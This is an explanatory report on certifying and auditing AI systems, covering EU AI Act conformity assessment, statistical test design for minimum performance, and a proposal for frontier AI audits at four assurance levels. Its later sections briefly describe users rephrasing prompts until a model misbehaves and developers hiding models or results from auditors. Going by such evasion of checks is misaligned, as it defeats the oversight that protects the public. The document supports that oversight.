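So the outside check applies mainly to biometrics and to products that already had inspectors. A hiring program or credit-scoring system can seriously harm people, but only its developer will check it. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, so a developer that approves a bad file still takes a risk.

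Notified bodies have a weakness too, because the developer pays them. The amendment made the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing some systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the Office must pass the work to a notified body, which the developer still pays directly.

### What a harmonised standard does

Harmonised standards are the official standards that determine a biometric developer's route. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requests them, and European standards organisations write them. JTC 21, a joint committee of two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, does most of this work for the AI Act.

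Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a developer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. Regulators assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a developer that meets the Act another way must describe its solution in the technical file and defend it if challenged.

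The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They were due by August 2025, but Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that they had been delayed to 2026. The first to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). No other AI standard appears to have been listed by early December.

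EN 18286 covers Article 17, so it concerns how a company works and sets no level of accuracy or fairness for its products. A company that fully follows the standard gets no presumption that its hiring program treats applicants fairly. It also does not let a biometric developer avoid a notified body, because that requires standards on the system itself. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, but Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* notes that the AI Office indicated in 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act.

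Whoever drafts those standards will therefore decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and when a face recognition company can stop paying for an outside assessor. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, addresses the openness of this drafting in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had earlier asked the Commission about the mix of experts on JTC 21.

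### Certifying an emotion reader without a standard

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a system while most of the standards were missing. They chose the software in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes according to the emotion the software detects in a viewer's face through a webcam. Emotion recognition is legal in an art gallery, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The Act has banned its use in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

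They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in place of a standard. It works like a long questionnaire about six qualities, which the assessor answers with evidence. They assessed two of the six, reliability and fairness, and left out others that also carried medium risk for lack of time. An earlier attempt had stalled because nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt it to be able to fix the problems they found.

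The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It came with no information about the age, sex or race of the people in its training photographs, so nobody could tell which groups of people it worked for. The documents also had not mentioned the model's low confidence in its answers, which averaged about 27% in testing, barely above the 25% expected if it rated all four emotions equally likely.

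The team added a third collection of photographs, labelled the faces by age, sex and race, and created altered copies with poor lighting, blur and simulated head coverings. They also built a larger model. Its accuracy was 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. It was right for nearly 70% of white faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces, but only 46% of faces of people over 70. The team did not correct this because they couldn't find more photographs of older people and expected few older people at the installation. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both qualities.

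The exercise clearly improved the software. The questions about fairness forced the team to find out who was in the data, and they published a poor result that a company might have kept to itself. But some of their conclusions needed a sceptical outsider:

- They wrote that demographic gaps were within acceptable bounds in every category they tested. The gap between people over 70 and everyone else was more than 20 percentage points. They did say that other uses would require a fix first, and a certificate could have said the same by limiting its scope to younger audiences.
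- They treated higher confidence as higher reliability. A model that is 79% confident and 68% correct is too sure of itself, if the 79% is an average over all its answers. The old model was not sure enough. A developer can also raise confidence by rescaling a model's scores, without changing a single answer.
- The 54% and the 68% came from different sets of photographs, so part of the improvement may be due to an easier test.
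- Another program had guessed the age, sex and race of each face, and its mistakes would carry over into the fairness figures.

An assessor could also have visited the installation. The team tested the model on existing photo collections and reported no trial with real visitors in front of the webcam. The tests measured only whether the model agreed with the photos' labels, but a viewer who looks afraid may be enjoying the film. The Act's preamble raises serious concerns about the scientific basis for reading emotions from faces.

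None of this required secret information, since the team published its code. The outsider's advantage would have been that it had no stake in the 60% target or in the decision to leave out older people. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that third-party certification would add validation, and that passing the catalogue does not mean a system complies with the Act. Without harmonised standards, Article 43 would have required a commercial developer of the same system to use a notified body instead of certifying itself.

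### The postponement

The amendment delayed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start.

Its preamble gives two main reasons. The standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity. Keeping the original date would therefore have raised costs by more than was justified. The preamble also mentions a risk that member states would interpret the rules differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission first proposed that the duties should begin only once the standards and support tools were in place. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which companies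 can plan around, but the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

Civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The most obvious objection to the delay is that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for protection the EU had already promised them. The timing was also unfair to companies that took the first deadline seriously, because they had to pay for their technical files before they knew whether they would need them, and they may put off preparing for the next deadline as a result.

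The exemption for older systems creates a less obvious problem. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the duties begin can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponement gives developers 16 more months to qualify a hiring program for this exemption, and those who do have a reason to leave the design alone later, even if a redesign would make the program fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

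Missing standards may not fully explain the delay. The same amendment cut other duties in the name of simplification, and the EU might have wanted to give industry more time even if JTC 21 had finished on schedule. The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, but the amendment's preamble lists those as late too.

Still, much of what the Act requires never depended on a standard. A developer can say where its training data came from, hand over signed test reports and list known weaknesses without anyone defining "appropriate" accuracy. The American rule gave developers about a year to fill in a similar list, and it started on time. The EU grouped the technical file, the instructions for use and the quality management system with requirements that did need standards, so all of them had to wait. It could have started with the disclosures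 in 2026 and added the judgement of conformity later. Some developers would have had to write parts of the file twice, and they would reasonably have complained, but regulators and the people writing the standards would by now have real files to learn from.

The supply of assessors was also behind schedule. A notified body must specify which kinds of AI it is competent to assess, and the list of codes for this arrived only with the July 2026 amendment. A body that wanted to assess the RIOT software would apply under one code for emotion recognition and another for systems that process images and video. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already inspect Annex I products may assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This does not help with biometrics, which has no existing inspectors.

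The new dates leave little time to finish the standards. According to Longterm Wiki, EN 18286 went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, so it took just under a year from then to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard on accuracy or data would have to go out for public comment by mid-December 2026 to be listed by 2 December 2027, and developers would then have no time to apply it. If the standards are late again, the company with the hiring program can describe and approve its own solution, while a face recognition company will have to find a notified body, which will have no harmonised standard for accuracy to test the system against.

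## TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue: testing a system against a stated use and a minimum performance

The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the required level to standards, most of which don't exist yet. Since 2019, TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has worked on a way for developers to commit to a specific level of accuracy for a particular use and for auditors to check it. Its first partner was the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The first edition of their audit catalogue, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2021. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second.

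The catalogue has three parts, which TÜV AUSTRIA calls pillars. Secure software development covers basics such as staff training, updates and access to data, and risky systems also need a separate security certificate. Ethics and data privacy covers whether anyone should build the system at all, where it processes personal data and whether it can track individuals. The functional requirements, which concern the data and the model, are the core. Their 13 sections follow a system from the first idea to daily use. Auditors found the mistakes listed in the right-hand column during real audits.

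| Section | What the developer has to show | A mistake that auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The business context and the exact task | A simple rule would have done the job |
| Quality and risk | Requirements written before development | Nobody had thought through the effect of wrong predictions |
| Application domain | Where the system will work, and on what | Data came only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, for a product meant for all of Europe |
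| Data collection | Sources and labelling | Filters imitated operating conditions that the model never saw |
| Data analysis | Data that cover the domain | Many duplicates |
| Pre-processing | Steps that others can repeat | Frames from one video were in both the training and the test data |
| Model development | Reasons for design choices | The test set was too small for a firm conclusion |
| Quantitative inspection | Statistical evidence that the model meets its minimum | The test rested on wrong assumptions |
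| Qualitative inspection | A look at individual decisions | The team studied successes and overlooked failures |
| Explainability | A search for ways the model could fail | Users saw explanations as a measure of reliability |
| Operation | Monitoring after release | Nobody would have noticed a change in the data |
| Failure handling | A safe response to unexpected inputs | The system kept no log of when its fallback took over |
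| Transparency | Technical documents and user guides | The documents had no record of changes |

The developer does most of the work, and the auditor judges it. To show that a model can withstand doctored inputs, for example, the developer has to work out how someone might attack it, consider defences, and run current attack methods against it. Schweighofer and colleagues say the development team must not see the test data, but they don't say whether the auditor or the developer draws the final sample. This matters because an auditor who only reads the results has to take the developer's word for where the test cases came from.

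The certificate states that the system meets high development standards, performs well for its intended use, and is robust against risks such as bias, security threats and operational failures. The scheme is not accredited, and its certificate does not replace a notified body's assessment under the AI Act. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have completed "several" audits of systems in production, but the white paper does not report how many systems failed. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture founded in 2023 to bring these audits to market, presented them in *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) as something companies can already use while legal requirements grow. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the TÜV organisations will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. The programme's pilots included one with the police of Baden-Württemberg.

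### Stating the use precisely

The catalogue's central idea is functional trustworthiness, which Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) set out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. It is the part of a system's trustworthiness that depends on the learned model rather than on the ordinary software around it. To establish it, a developer defines the application domain precisely enough to draw random samples from it, sets minimum performance requirements that reflect the risks, and tests the model against those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

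They think this is necessary because nobody can predict what a large model has learned. It may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. They compare such a model to a vegetable knife that squashes crooked cucumbers and can't cut one variety of apple. Someone who has watched an ordinary knife cut five vegetables can safely guess what it will do to a sixth, but the only way to find out what a learned model will do with a new input is to test it. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such tests, so the paper's call to make them compulsory involves a conflict of interest, although the statistics behind it are standard.

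Suppose a program looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. "Detects wrist fractures" states its purpose but is too vague for choosing test cases. Under the catalogue, the developer would first describe where the X-rays come from, such as adults at Austrian emergency departments. It would then set technical conditions, such as the machines, the resolution and the position of the hand. Finally, it would write down how to draw a sample, for example by listing every wrist X-ray that these departments took last month and picking from the list at random. A hospital could then tell whether its own X-rays qualify, and an outsider could repeat the test.

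Schweighofer and colleagues show how much measured accuracy depends on how the test sample is drawn. Their example is a system that inspects painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. Suppose it judges 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones. Its accuracy is 69% on a random sample of production and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use to a factory that makes only red parts, where accuracy would be 5%.

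People may still read the definition differently. For example, they may disagree about whether an adult with an old plaster cast counts. The catalogue relies on what an average informed user would understand, an idea similar to the "average consumer" in product liability law. That gives an auditor a basis for argument, but it won't settle every case.

### Setting the minimum

The developer derives minimum requirements from the business case, the law and an analysis of the risks. Nessler and colleagues explain that in ordinary engineering, the likelihood of a failure is usually a given, and risk managers work around it. For a learned model, the developer instead chooses a target likelihood and has to show that the model meets it. If a hospital takes 10,000 wrist X-rays a year, an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong readings. The hospital might accept that only if a radiologist also looks at every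 image.

A single error rate can hide the errors that matter. If a quarter of the X-rays show a fracture, and the program misses 3% of those fractures but makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is only 0.75%. A sensible developer would therefore set a separate limit for missed fractures. One of the mistakes auditors found was choosing a metric that ignored such risks.

The developer also has to choose a measure of fairness. The developer of the applicant-screening program could promise to select equal shares of men and women, or equal shares of the men and women who are qualified. Researchers have proved that a system generally can't satisfy both. The American rule for health software also left the metric to the developer, but the catalogue requires the developer to choose it, justify it and set a limit before the test. This makes it harder to pick whichever metric looks best afterwards.

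Schweighofer and colleagues let developers decide whether critical requirements need stronger evidence, based on how much remaining risk they are "willing to bear". This is a weakness, because patients bear most of the risk of a missed fracture. An auditor can reject a poor justification, but if the scheme sets no minimum of its own, certifiers will struggle to explain why one product had to reach 99% and a rival only 97%.

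### Why a test set from elsewhere won't do

Suppose the developer skips the sampling and tests the program on 2,000 X-rays from a public collection, where it gets 99.5% right. This score is good evidence about the patients and machines in that collection, but it puts no limit on the error rate in Austria unless somebody knows how far the collection overlaps with the X-rays taken there. If they don't overlap at all, the program could score 99.5% on the collection and still be wrong about every Austrian patient.

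Even a careful imitation of the original data can differ from it. Researchers followed the original procedure to build new test sets for ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, and leading models were still less accurate on them.

Test cases can also be too close to the training data. An early version of a pneumonia model used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and its developers split the images at random into training and validation sets. Many patients therefore had images in both, and the model could recognise features of a patient instead of signs of pneumonia. When the developers later kept all of each patient's images in the same set, performance dropped. Schweighofer and colleagues give a subtler example, in which recordings of one bird species are MP3 files and those of another are WAV files. A model can then identify the species from the file format without learning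 anything about birdsong.

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that a certification body could build one excellent test set and run every applicant's product on it, because once a fixed test set has commercial importance, nobody can rule out that information from it reaches the developers. Using a single set would be much cheaper, and keeping it secret would help for a while, but every pass or fail reveals something about its contents to the applicant.

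They are just as dismissive of rules that require representative training data, because the contents of the training set don't determine how the model will treat each group, and only a test of the finished model can establish that. This is a fair criticism of the EU's approach, and of the training data entries in the American list if anyone takes them as proof. Those entries are still useful as a warning about which patients to test first.

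### How many cases the test needs

Say the developer wants to claim that the program's error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the program would read each randomly chosen X-ray correctly with a probability of 0.99, and would read *n* in a row correctly with a probability of 0.99 to the power *n*. The test has to be long enough for this to happen no more than 5% of the time:

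*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

So the developer needs 299 X-rays, and the program can't make a single error on them. The 95% means that a program that falls short of the claim will pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a program that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how many bad programs are submitted.

A test that allows no errors often fails good programs. A program with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing a few errors lets more good programs pass but requires more test cases. If the test allows three errors, the developer needs 773 cases.

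| Errors allowed | X-rays needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it starts with 299 X-rays, finds an error, extends the test to 473 in the hope of finding no more, and continues down the table until it passes or runs out of rows. A program with a true error rate of 1% would then pass about 11% of the time, more than double the stated 5%. An auditor who sees only the final result, three errors in 773, can't tell that the developer kept extending the test.

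Schweighofer and colleagues work through a less demanding example, with a minimum accuracy of 90%. Getting 94 out of 100 cases right does not show that a model meets the minimum, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 out of 200, also 94%, that probability falls to 3.2%, and the model passes. A certificate that reports "94% accurate" without the number of cases therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge whether the model met the minimum.

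Rare errors are a bigger obstacle because showing that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without one, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each case. Nessler and colleagues accept that this effort is often unavoidable. They allow developers to draw more cases from critical situations, or to use some synthetic cases, if they can justify it mathematically.

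### Five patient groups

Now suppose the claim has to hold for each of five age groups, and patients over 80 account for 5% of the X-rays. A random sample of 299 X-rays would include about 15 from that group. Reading all 15 correctly would rule out only error rates above 18%. The program could still be wrong about 8% of the over-80s and 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate would then be about 0.9%, and it would qualify for a certificate that gave only the overall figure.

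To support the claim for every group, the developer needs 299 X-rays from each, or 1,495 in all, and the system must make no errors on them. The developer would have to seek out patients over 80, since a purely random sample would need nearly 6,000 X-rays to include 299 from that group.

Whether five tests require stricter evidence than one depends on what the certificate states. If it lists the groups for which the program passed, each test could add a false entry. A program just bad enough that it should fail in all five groups would get at least one false entry up to 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226). Schweighofer and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of tests. With five groups, the permitted chance is 1% for each, which requires 459 X-rays per group, or 2,295 in all.

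The correction isn't needed if the developer gets a certificate only when the program passes the test for all five groups, because a program that is bad for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But this rule makes good programs more likely to fail. A program with a true error rate of 0.1% in every group has a 74% chance of passing each test of 299 X-rays, but only a 22% chance of passing all five. Allowing up to three errors in 773 X-rays per group raises the chance of passing all five to 96%, but requires 3,865 X-rays in total.

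### When the patients or the program change

The test result predicts the program's performance only while the program receives the same mix of X-rays. Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older people, and the share of patients over 80 rises from 5% to 15%. With the error rates above, the overall error rate rises from 0.9% to 1.6%, and the certified claim is no longer true even though the program hasn't changed.

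A rise in the error rate is often hard to notice directly, because somebody would have to establish the right answer for new X-rays. The catalogue therefore also has developers monitor the inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a theorem that the error rate can't change by more than the distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of cases. In the example this distance is 10 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate stays below about 11%. The actual rise was far smaller. Monitoring the inputs can show that the certificate's guarantee has lapsed, but somebody still has to check a new sample to find out whether the program got worse.

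The theorem also assumes that the right answer for a given X-ray stays the same. If doctors start treating hairline cracks they used to ignore, the program's error rate rises, but the monitor raises no alarm because the images look the same as before.

Testing each group separately gives some protection here. If the error rate is below 1% in all five age groups, no change in their shares can push the overall rate above 1%.

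When the developer retrains the program, the old test results no longer apply and the new version needs its own test. Each test is another chance for an inadequate model to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per test, the chance of approving at least one inadequate model over three tests rises to 14%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing a total of 5% among the versions in advance. A developer that plans three versions might assign 2% to the first and 1.5% to each of the others. The first version then needs to classify 390 X-rays without an error. If it passes, its 2% carries over to the second version, which then has 3.5% and needs only 334 X-rays. If the second version fails, its 3.5% is lost, and the third has to pass at 1.5%, which takes 418 X-rays.

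The developer also needs new X-rays for each test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts an audit as a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that passes. That aim is sensible, but a second test on the same X-rays would prove little, because the developers have already learned from the program's mistakes on them.

This suits a program that changes once a year. For models that developers update constantly, Nessler and colleagues concede that nobody can test every version as rigorously as the first. They suggest allowing a small number of controlled updates before a new assessment. Schweighofer and colleagues describe their procedures for retraining as ongoing research.

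### The Swiss scheme: from an objective to a metric

A Swiss team from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX started instead with the 38 laws, standards and guidelines behind *AI Assessment in Practice* and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which may be a process the developer must follow, a document it must write or a technical method it must apply. The 95 technical methods the team collected supply the measurements.

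Under one objective, the applicant should define metrics for performance and reliability. It does this by choosing suitable metrics for each main task, justifying the choice, and stating the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. The developer of the ship software might choose the share of vessels found and state that it expects 95%. To test reliability in fog, it might then use one of the technical methods to blur the images step by step and measure how quickly that share falls. The team runs such methods in an automated pipeline and tracks the objectives in Jira, a common project management tool, so that an assessor can trace a requirement to a result.

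At the time of the paper, the scheme had 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, spread unevenly:

| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

An earlier version of the catalogue had 256 means of compliance for transparency and reliability alone, and the team trimmed this one to 158. The team planned to add data governance next, then fairness and privacy.

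The Swiss scheme shows an applicant more clearly which legal requirement each piece of work serves, but TÜV AUSTRIA's is stricter about what a performance figure must represent. As worded, the Swiss objective on metrics doesn't require a random sample from the place of use, so a developer could meet it with a test set from somewhere else. The Swiss scheme covers whether data are representative in its part on data governance, which was still to come.

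The two also differ on explanations of a model's decisions. The Swiss scheme has a separate objective for explanations, which an applicant with a simple linear model can meet by naming the inputs with the most weight. Schweighofer and colleagues see explanation methods as a way to look for faults, and perhaps to understand the data better, but not as a direct reason to trust a prediction. An explanation may reveal that a model relies on a watermark in the image, but they know of no way to confirm that the model relies on the right features.

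Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) summarise two studies of practitioners, which suggest that certification will depend mainly on how a developer built its system rather than on testing. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue partly supports this, since only one of its 13 functional sections consists of the statistical test. In 2023 Nessler and two colleagues wrote that precise definition and proper testing were the only difference between a trustworthy system and a careless one. In a white paper they co-wrote two years later, all three called it "an illusion to assume that performance tests alone are sufficient". The later view is more convincing. Testing is needed because a good development process can't reveal a program's error rate, but a hospital also needs to know whether anyone will notice when that rate changes, which the test doesn't show.

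### Language models

A general-purpose language model has no stated use from which to draw a sample. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of such models to future work. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues had proposed certifying how a system responds to typical first prompts as a partial solution.

This works best when a company has given the model a narrow job. Imagine a bank whose chatbot answers customers' questions about card fees. The bank can draw 299 opening questions at random from last month's conversations, have staff check the answers against its price list, and claim an error rate below 1% if they find no mistakes. If the staff notice only 70% of wrong answers, the same result only supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

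Later turns in a conversation are harder to sample. What a customer asks next depends on the chatbot's last answer, so last month's follow-up questions reflect the answers last month's model gave. The bank would need to observe people talking to the new version or limit the certificate to first answers.

Random sampling also fails against people who want the model to misbehave. They rephrase a request until one version works, and such prompts rarely appear in a sample of ordinary ones. A developer would need to test about 300,000 ordinary prompts without getting a harmful answer to show that they produce one less than once in 100,000 times, and that would still reveal little about what a determined user could extract. Nessler and colleagues therefore suggest that the law require only that a model not produce unethical output nobody asked for, which ordinary sampling can test.

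BSI, the British standards and certification company, launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model service is for organisations that have adapted a model to their own purposes. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent tests of the model's outputs in realistic use cases, "against defined, measurable criteria". BSI avoids the hardest part of defining a domain by testing the adapted model instead of the general model underneath.

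However, BSI's page for the service doesn't name the metrics, the number of test cases or the pass mark. A customer who hears that the bank's chatbot passed can't tell who chose the questions, or whether it answered 94 out of 100 correctly or 770 out of 773. BSI lists its general AI performance test under "Get Certified" and its language model test under "Assessment". The general test covers accuracy, bias, robustness and whether the data are representative. BSI also offers independent checks for declining performance after release.

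## Assurance levels for frontier AI developers: saying how far a finding can be trusted

TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is for testing one system for one use and doesn't yet cover general-purpose language models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the company that builds the model. Auditors would also have to say how far their findings depend on what the company tells them. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for this, from a few weeks of testing to permanent checks that could catch a company trying to cheat.

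The proposal covers developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It deals mainly with models whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) the developer keeps private. It appeared in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a former policy chief at OpenAI. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute doesn't aim to be the auditor itself, though it plans some pilots. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that carry out or sell assessments.

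Its predecessor is a 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which also had Brundage as lead author. That report examined how developers could make claims that outsiders could verify, and it recommended third-party auditing among other measures.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't judge from public disclosure alone how far to trust the most capable systems. Some details have to stay secret, because a full account of how a developer blocks requests for help with weapons would help people get around the block. Other details mean little to non-experts. A company may use its riskiest models only internally, where no customer can test them. When a company publishes a test result, readers can't tell whether it softened or withheld worse ones.

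The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much companies publish by scoring developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives an average score of 37 for October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025.

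Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators and made several others harder to meet. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index. IBM came first, and two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, came last.

FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) lists dataset sizes, parameter counts and the cost of computation among the basic facts that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI increasingly withhold. In reply to the index's question about how it acquires data, OpenAI said that it crawls the internet for public data and licenses data from third parties, among other methods. This answer gives the kinds of source it used, but not which websites or how much data came from each.

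These scores show that most companies publish too little for outsiders to judge them, but they don't show that companies are unable to publish enough. IBM's first place suggests that most could publish much more, although its models are not among the most capable. A better argument for audits is that a developer could disclose everything the index covers and still be wrong about its own system. The American disclosure list for health software had the same limitation.

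Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly move information out of public view, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create trust either. The two positions are compatible, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish at least a summary of each report. Still, a company could use a confidential audit as an excuse to publish less.

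### What an audit of one model can miss

An auditor can be right about the model it tested and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The company also runs a riskier version, perhaps an internal one with fewer safeguards.
- It relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the test.
- Safe parts combine badly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many of its actions together.
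- The product is secure but the servers that store the weights are not, and a thief could run the stolen model without any safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

Under the paper's proposal, auditors would therefore examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm that develops from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. This is much broader than checking a management system against ISO/IEC 42001 or measuring one system's accuracy.

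### The four levels

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer used to gold and silver certificates could easily mistake a high level for a sign of good safeguards. The cost estimates below are loose, as the paper stresses.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
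|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving it | $1 million or more |
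| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't reliably help with novel cyberattacks and that the company never releases a model before a safety review.

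At level 1, the auditor runs its own private tests on several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel attacks. A skilled attacker might still draw out an ability that the tests missed. On the second claim, the auditor can read the written review procedure and interview a few people, but it can't tell whether staff follow the procedure when a deadline is close. It also has to rely on the company's account of how it trained the model and what other models exist.

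A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, which could reveal that the company had published only its best results. It would read the records of the release decision and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. It would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model it tested. It could then say that the company held the review before this release. But it would look only at samples, and a company that tried to hide a whole model from it would probably succeed.

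Level 3 is meant to close most of that gap. The auditor stays for years, watches training runs and releases as they happen, and can examine anything. It also checks how the company uses its computing power. If the chips could have done 100 units of work last month and the records account for only 92, the auditor can ask what happened to the other eight. These checks would let the auditor report that the company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

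At level 4, auditors assume a rich and determined company is trying to fool them. Several teams that share no staff or tools check each other's conclusions, and they destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

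The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because assessors can already carry out assessments at that level. This would improve on the situation at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because their newest capabilities are the least understood and the public learns little about a company that runs many systems from a finding about one. "Leading" might mean any company that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope from level 2 upwards as the most expansive known in the literature.

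Level 1 is the weak point because a company could advertise itself as audited after an engagement so short that, as Brundage and colleagues admit, some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. The recommendation makes sense only if the assurance level always appears next to the finding.

Levels 3 and 4 depend on methods that don't work well enough yet. Nobody can reliably account for all of a large company's computing power. One system lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets. It has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside real products. In January 2026 the paper suggested that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. It projected that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026, but as of early December no auditor appears to have published a finding at that level.

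### Findings that state their assumptions and expire

Two of the proposal's rules would also work in a far simpler scheme: each finding must state the assumptions it depends on, and it lapses when one of them fails. OpenAI supports part of the first rule in its advice on outside evaluations, where it says the most useful reports specify the claim the test was meant to examine.

Suppose a coding assistant receives a certificate on 1 March with three findings:

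1. Version 4.1, with its hacking filter on and no ability to run code, solved 6 of the auditor's 200 hacking tasks.
2. The head of security approved version 4.1 before its release.
3. Company rules require such an approval for every release.

On 1 April the developer replaces it with version 4.2, which can run code. The first finding lapses at once because two of its conditions no longer hold, even if nobody has shown that version 4.2 is dangerous. The second remains true but does not cover the new version. The third stands until the company changes its rules. If the certificate had read only "this coding assistant is safe", a customer in April could not have known that most of the evidence was out of date.

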